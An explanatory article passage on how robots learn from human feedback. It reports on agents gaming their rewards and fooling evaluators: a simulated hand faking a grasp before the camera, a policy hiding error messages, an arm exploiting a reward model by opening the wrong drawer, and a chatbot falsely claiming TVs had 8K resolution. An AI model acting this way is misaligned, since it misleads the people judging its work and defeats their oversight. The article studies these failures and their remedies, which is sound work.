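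Cultural differences could be more harmful because they can affect what a gesture means, not just how often people use it. If a detector treated a head movement as a "yes" when the observer meant "no", more data would only reinforce the robot's error. Hayes and colleagues mention possible differences in nodding and head-shaking between South-East Asia and Europe or the United States. But all their participants were native English speakers who had lived in the United States for 26 years on average, so the results can't show how large the effect is. The researchers propose culture as a topic for a follow-up study.

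People also differ in how willing they are to criticise. Several participants in the cute-robot study encouraged both versions, and some said the robot was trying its best. Four of Hayes and colleagues' 11 participants partly blamed themselves for the robot's failures, for instance because they might have skipped a dance move. Someone who feels responsible for a mistake has a reason to be lenient, and the robot then receives too little criticism for the errors its teacher found hardest to explain.

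Calibrating a program to one person should help with all these differences, but the evidence is limited. Calibration made the neckband cameras much more accurate, but part of that gain may have come from how the researchers chose the test data.

A person's calibration would also have to remain valid when the task changes. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) tested this by estimating β, the number that represents a person's reliability in Jeon and colleagues' formula, for simulated people with built-in biases. For short-sighted people, the best estimate of β stayed much the same across different reward functions, so a robot could measure it on one task and use it on another. The estimate varied more for people who were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. No value of β describes a biased person exactly, because β represents only random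 error. A low β makes the robot give such a person's feedback less weight, but doesn't indicate in which direction they err.

### Praise as a message

Reinforcement learning assumes that the learner wants as much reward as possible. Someone who praises a dog for a correct step may instead expect it to take the praise as a message that the step was right. Ho and colleagues designed an experiment to distinguish these two ways of teaching.

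In one study, 39 people saw a grid of nine tiles. A virtual dog was supposed to follow a path from one corner to a house in the opposite corner without walking through the flower beds. In each of 24 trials, a different dog moved by one tile, and the participant responded on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock to treats, with scolding, no response and praise in between.

A dog could follow the path for three steps and then return to its starting point through the flower beds. Participants' feedback for these six steps added up to +1.20 on average, where a single treat counted as +1. A reward-maximising dog would therefore have kept circling without entering the house. Feedback from 36 of the 39 participants contained at least one loop with a positive total.

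Ho and colleagues asked participants what feedback a dog would want. For example, 35 of the 39 said a dog would prefer two scoldings and four praises to no response at all. The researchers counted the loops through the flower beds as profitable only if the participant's own answers implied that the dog would want the feedback, so participants had not simply misjudged what dogs like. Participants used reward and punishment about equally overall, so the circling trap can arise without a general bias towards praise, as long as the praise on the way forward outweighs the punishment on the way back.

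Ho and colleagues found almost no difference between physical and verbal feedback when they repeated the experiment with 80 people. Half could give only physical rewards and punishments (treats and shocks), and half could give only verbal messages (praise and scolding). Profitable loops appeared in the feedback of 36 of the 40 people in the physical group and 35 of the 40 in the verbal group. In further experiments, participants taught programs that actually learned from the feedback, some by maximising it and others by interpreting it. Ho and colleagues conclude from all the experiments that people have a strong bias towards using feedback as communication. Sarin, Ho and colleagues, in *Punishment*, report a similar expectation, namely that a punishment which communicates disapproval without imposing a loss on the recipient will work as well as one that imposes a loss.

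A robot can interpret feedback as a message by asking which policy the observer probably has in mind. It starts with a belief about each possible policy π and updates it with every piece of feedback f on an action a in state s:

P(π | all feedback) ∝ P(π) · P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π) · P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π) · …

Suppose a robot arm is holding a cup near a shelf. It gets +1 whenever it moves towards the shelf and −0.5 whenever it moves away, and the attempt ends when it reaches the shelf. If the arm is one step from the shelf and discounts future rewards with γ = 0.99, finishing gives a total reward of 1, but moving back and forth forever gives about 25.

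Now suppose the arm instead treats the feedback as evidence of what the observer wants. It starts with even odds that the observer wants it to move towards the shelf or away from it, and assumes that people praise right moves and punish wrong ones 90 per cent of the time. After the observer praises it once for moving closer and scolds it once for moving away, the odds that the observer wants the cup on the shelf are 0.9 × 0.9 to 0.1 × 0.1, or 81 to 1. Another trip back and forth would only raise those odds.

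TAMER avoids this problem for a closely related reason. With γ = 0, the action that earns the most immediate praise is usually the one the observer considers right, so it makes little difference whether the robot treats praise as a reward to maximize or as a judgment of its action.

But people don't all give the same kind of feedback. Ho and colleagues sorted their 39 participants by feedback pattern. Fifteen mostly rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Sixteen instead judged where the dog ended up, and praised it for stepping on the path even if it was walking away from the house. The remaining eight fell into smaller groups. The numbers depend on the sorting method. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an early report on the same experiment, reports 17 people in each of the two large groups and five in a third. Only one person in that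 analysis gave feedback suited to a learner that maximises reward.

Praise for any step on the path would also mislead a robot that took it to mean "this was the right move". An arm might learn that carrying a cup away from the shelf is as good as carrying it closer, because the observer was pleased that the cup stayed upright. Most of the people who taught this way understood the task, since 11 of the 16 mentioned the house when describing the goal. Ho and colleagues suggest they may have been teaching in stages, first to stay on the path and then to reach the house. A robot could work out which of the two meanings better explains a person's feedback, or it could ask the person.

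These experiments involved virtual learners and deliberate feedback, so they are most relevant to button presses and spoken praise. A person who winces as a cup slips isn't trying to tell the robot anything, and may be reacting more to the cup than to the robot's last movement. Once people know that the robot is watching their faces, they can start using their expressions to communicate with it, as the museum visitors who taught Mario did. A system trained on spontaneous smiles could misinterpret these deliberate ones.

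## Could a robot learn to look successful instead of succeeding?

In 2017, a simulated robot hand learned to look as if it were grasping an object, because the people judging it couldn't see the difference. More recent robots have exploited errors in the reward models used in place of human judges, and the resulting mistakes carried over to a physical arm. There is much less evidence of a robot learning to make people smile at the expense of its task.

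### The apparent grasp

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp items but instead put its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the evaluators. The training method comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). People compare pairs of one- to two-second clips, and their choices are used to train a reward model. The policy learns from the model's scores, and people keep judging clips of its latest behaviour.

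A robot can learn to fool its evaluators without intending to, or having any concept of an evaluator. At first it moves at random. In some clips the hand happens to cover the object, and people prefer these to clips where the hand is far away. The reward model learns to score such images higher, and the policy shifts towards the movements that produce them. In a flat image, a hand well in front of an object can look much like a hand around it. The false grasp is also easier to find by trial and error, because it works at many points between the camera and the object, while a real grasp requires the fingers to close in exactly the right place.

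Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons throughout training prevents the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. If the reward model overrates a behaviour that people dislike, that behaviour soon appears in new clips and people mark it down. This didn't help with the grasp because people liked what they saw. The method also allows for a 10 per cent chance that a person answers at random, but this doesn't correct an error that everyone makes.

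OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. The company reported no success rates, so the case shows that a robot can fool its evaluators but not how often this happens.

### When approval and success come apart

Suppose policy A grasps a mug in 70 per cent of attempts, and evaluators can always tell whether it succeeded. Policy B grasps the mug in 40 per cent of attempts but looks successful in another 45 per cent.

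| | Succeeds | Only looks successful | Evaluators approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 70% | 0% | 70% |
| Policy B | 40% | 45% | 85% |

If each approval is worth 1, A averages 0.70 per attempt and B averages 0.85, so the robot learns to choose B. More ratings would only make B's higher reward more certain.

Pairwise comparisons have the same problem. If evaluators see one attempt by each policy, only B's looks successful in 25.5 per cent of pairs and only A's in 10.5 per cent, so they would prefer B in 71 per cent of the pairs where only one attempt looks successful. If they could see the whole scene, they would prefer A in 78 per cent of the pairs where only one attempt succeeded.

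### Evaluators who see only part of the scene

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a general result about this problem. In its model, evaluators see only part of what happened, form a belief about the rest, and compare attempts by how good they expect each one to be. The learning program wrongly assumes that the evaluators saw everything.

Let J be a policy's true average total reward and J_obs the average that evaluators would estimate from what they see. The two are related by

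J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

where E⁺ is the average amount by which evaluators overestimate the policy's attempts and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate them. With unlimited comparisons, training favours the policy with the highest J_obs.

Suppose the policy that training favours has a higher J_obs than the truly best policy but a lower J. Its E⁺ − E⁻ must then be larger, so evaluators must overestimate it more than the best policy, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first deceptive inflation. Policy B is an example, with an E⁺ of 0.45 compared with 0 for policy A. They call the second overjustification, in which a policy does worse work to make its work more visible. An arm would be overjustifying if it held every cup up to the camera and shelved fewer cups as a result.

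The proof assumes that the same situation always looks the same to the evaluators, and that they choose according to Jeon and colleagues' formula for noisy choices, applied to what they believe happened. It also assumes that they don't know the robot's policy. An ideal reasoner who knew the policy exactly would judge it correctly on average even without watching. People are less consistent than the formula implies, and Lang and colleagues expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad. But the theorem doesn't imply that a limited view always does harm, since the policy that looks best may also be the best.

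The reward also depends on what evaluators assume about things they can't see. In one of the paper's simulated examples, a program installs software and can hide error messages. Hiding them increases its reward if evaluators rarely suspect that a missing message means a hidden failure, but not if they are suspicious enough. The trained programs switched behaviour at exactly the predicted level of suspicion. Evaluators of the 2017 hand could likewise have assumed that an object they couldn't see wasn't in the hand. But too much suspicion encourages overjustification, because honest work that leaves no visible trace then gets too little reward.

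### Rewards for opening the wrong drawer

A reward model that replaces the evaluators adds its own mistakes. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a policy trained only on scores from a vision-language model, a general AI model that interprets images and text. The predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task because it had learned to exploit cases where the model assigned reward too early.

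In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a failure that is harder to spot than a robot that never succeeds. They trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open, using scores from the reward model Robometer and, separately, the simulator's own measure of task completion. They then ran the trained policies on a physical arm.

| Reward used in training | Simulation: success | Simulation: wrong drawer | Physical arm: success | Physical arm: wrong drawer |
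|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Measured task completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

With Robometer, the arm succeeded more often but also opened the wrong drawer more often. An engineer who tracked only the success rate would have seen steady improvement. Training on RoboReward, the model from Lee and colleagues, had the same effect in simulation. On the physical arm, the two rewards differed in wrong-drawer failures by 14.2 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from about 4 to 25, so the direction of the difference is more certain than its size.

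Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that penalises a policy for moving too far from where it started. In the ideal case, the share of each kind of attempt changes according to

new share ∝ old share · exp(score / β)

where a larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. The table applies this to the starting policy with β = 0.5, chosen for illustration, and treats every attempt of one kind as having the same score.

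| Outcome | Share before | Average Robometer score | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.64 | 30% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.61 | 23% |
| Other failures | 69% | 0.18 | 47% |

Robometer scored successes slightly higher than wrong-drawer attempts, but both became more common because they replaced failures that scored much lower. An outcome only has to score higher than the attempts it can replace to become more common.

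This also explains why the usual test of a reward model missed the problem. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85 per cent of the time, because most failures were obvious. When the failure was a wrong-drawer attempt, this fell to 54 per cent, barely better than chance. *Robometer* reports an earlier experiment with a learning robot in which the model correctly detected 18 successes and made no false detections, so good results on one task are weak evidence of how a reward model will perform on another.

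A person watching the arm would probably have noticed the wrong drawer at once. *CriticHack* is therefore strong evidence that robots can exploit a substitute for human judgement, but not that they can fool people, as the 2017 hand did.

### Earning smiles without doing the task

Implicit reactions also depend on what people can see. If a robot lost reward for every grimace, it could avoid the penalty by dropping cups only when nobody was looking. The proof by Lang and colleagues doesn't cover this case, because it concerns deliberate comparisons. Another weakness of implicit reactions is that someone may smile just because the robot is funny, whereas an evaluator comparing two grasps is trying to judge them.

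In *How to Shape the Humor of a Robot*, Weber, Ritschel and colleagues (2018) had a small physical robot entertain 24 students with jokes, grimaces and sounds. Its only reward was the average of two estimates, one for smiling and one for laughter, measured from the punchline onwards. The robot learned which kinds of joke and grimace each person liked. In the first session, it amused people significantly more than a version that chose at random, with 12 people in each group. The two versions did not clearly differ over both sessions, and Weber and colleagues suspect that first impressions carried over.

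This robot's task was to amuse people, so it did nothing wrong. The experiment shows only that smiles and laughter can shape a robot's behaviour within 25 jokes or other actions. We can only predict what would happen if the robot also had other work to do. Suppose a coffee robot gets a smile after 30 per cent of correct orders and after 60 per cent of orders in which it makes a show of fumbling the cup. If smiles are its only reward, it will learn to fumble. This is plausible because the customers in the hallway often smiled at the real coffee robot's errors, though that robot wasn't learning from their reactions.

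A partial parallel comes from *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), in which chatbots rewarded when users typed "ha" or "lol" became extremely supportive and cheerful compared with other bots. This may be harmless in conversation, but a robot that could earn its reward by acting cheerful might not learn to shelve the cups.

A learner can also affect how much feedback people give. In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues programmed a Tetris player to choose worse moves whenever its trainer gave feedback less often. Among people who had trained reasonably good players, this version received more feedback than one that always chose its best move, though the difference was only marginally significant. Across all participants, the players programmed this way learned to play less well. The researchers built in this behaviour, but a robot rewarded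 for any kind of attention might learn it by itself, much as the lunar lander learned to avoid takeovers by hovering.

### Observers who steer the robot

Observers can exploit the robot too. In the study by Li and colleagues, museum visitors posed for the camera to help Mario learn, but other people may have different aims. Cui and colleagues warn of harmful manipulation, but this is still only a prediction.

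Suppose a delivery robot in a hospital adds up ten people's reactions to each route. Nine are mildly pleased with the shortest route and contribute +0.1 each. The tenth wants the robot to stay away from their office and scowls, which contributes −1. The total is −0.1, so one scowl outweighs the other nine reactions. Limiting each person's contribution to 0.1 in either direction would raise the total to +0.8, but it would also reduce the effect of a sincere scowl, perhaps from someone the robot had nearly hit.

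### A better view of the work

More camera views help if they show what the first camera misses. In the example of the two policies, suppose a second camera exposes a share c of B's false successes. Evaluators then approve 85 − 45c per cent of B's attempts, so A gets more approval once c is more than a third. But the learner may later find a behaviour that looks right from both angles. The white lines in the 2017 scene are direct evidence that better depth information can correct the false appearance of a grasp. Lang and colleagues also suggest combining cheap judgements based on a partial view with some expensive ones based on a full view.

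The evidence for touch and force sensing is less direct. In *CriticHack*, training on measured task completion raised success without a clear increase in wrong-drawer failures. The simulator measured completion by how far each drawer had moved, which a position sensor could measure on a physical drawer. A force sensor in the fingers could detect that the 2017 hand was holding nothing. But if the reward depended on force alone, the hand could earn it by squeezing the edge of the table, so the sensor would work best alongside a camera.

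If evaluators' view can't be improved, a program can try to account for what they don't see. Lang and colleagues tested such a program in four simulated cases where ordinary training had failed. It found the best policy in three, one of them by luck. The program required an exact description of the evaluator's beliefs, which would be very difficult to get for a real person in a kitchen.

Luo and colleagues corrected the reward. After each simulated attempt, their software put every object the instruction didn't mention back in its original place, rendered the images again and scored the new images with Robometer. Opening the wrong drawer then earned very little. On the physical arm, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 per cent of attempts, compared with 24.2 per cent for ordinary Robometer training, and the success rates were about the same. In a task where the arm had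 to stack a particular cube, the correction reduced wrong-cube stacks from 20 per cent to none and raised success from 19 to 82 per cent. The method requires a simulator to move the objects back, so it wouldn't work for a robot that learns only in a physical kitchen.

They also propose a check before training. An engineer runs the starting policy, labels its attempts, and sees whether a particular kind of failure scores higher on average than the attempts it could replace. The check was right in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training. The check took at most 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. But the engineer has to think of the failure first, and the starting policy has to produce it already. An engineer who hadn't imagined a hand posing in front of the camera would probably have labelled those attempts as successes.

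### Waiting for the outcome

Some false successes become obvious if the evaluator waits. In one error that Lee and colleagues describe, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave full marks to an arm that was still holding a toy monkey above a towel. If the evaluator had waited for the gripper to open and move away, the final image would have shown whether the monkey was on the towel.

The best evidence for delaying the ratings comes from chatbots. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), chatbots advised simulated customers who couldn't see the products' features. When the bots learned from ratings given straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose but the real value of the customers' purchases fell below zero, which was worse than buying nothing. One bot claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, when neither did. When the evaluator saw a simulation of how the purchase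 turned out before rating the bot, both satisfaction and real value rose. Another language model played most of the customers and evaluators, but an online study with people also favoured the later ratings.

The outcome of a robot's physical task is often easy to observe, since a cup either stays on the shelf or falls off. But waiting to judge the outcome makes it harder to tell which action caused it. If someone finds a cracked cup the next morning, the robot may have handled it several times, and a person may have dropped it in between.

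### A separate judge

Engineers can also test a robot with a different judge from the one that trained it, because the training judge can favor a less successful policy. In *CriticHack*, training on Robometer raised the policy's average Robometer score by 0.137, while training on measured task completion raised it by 0.062. Yet the policy trained on Robometer succeeded less often and opened the wrong drawer far more often than the one trained on task completion.

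Luo and colleagues recommend monitoring training with measurements that don't depend on the reward. The same principle applies to human evaluators, but using different people isn't enough if they have the same blind spot. A new group watching the 2017 hand through the original camera would probably have approved of it too. They would have needed a side view, or permission to ask the robot to lift the object.
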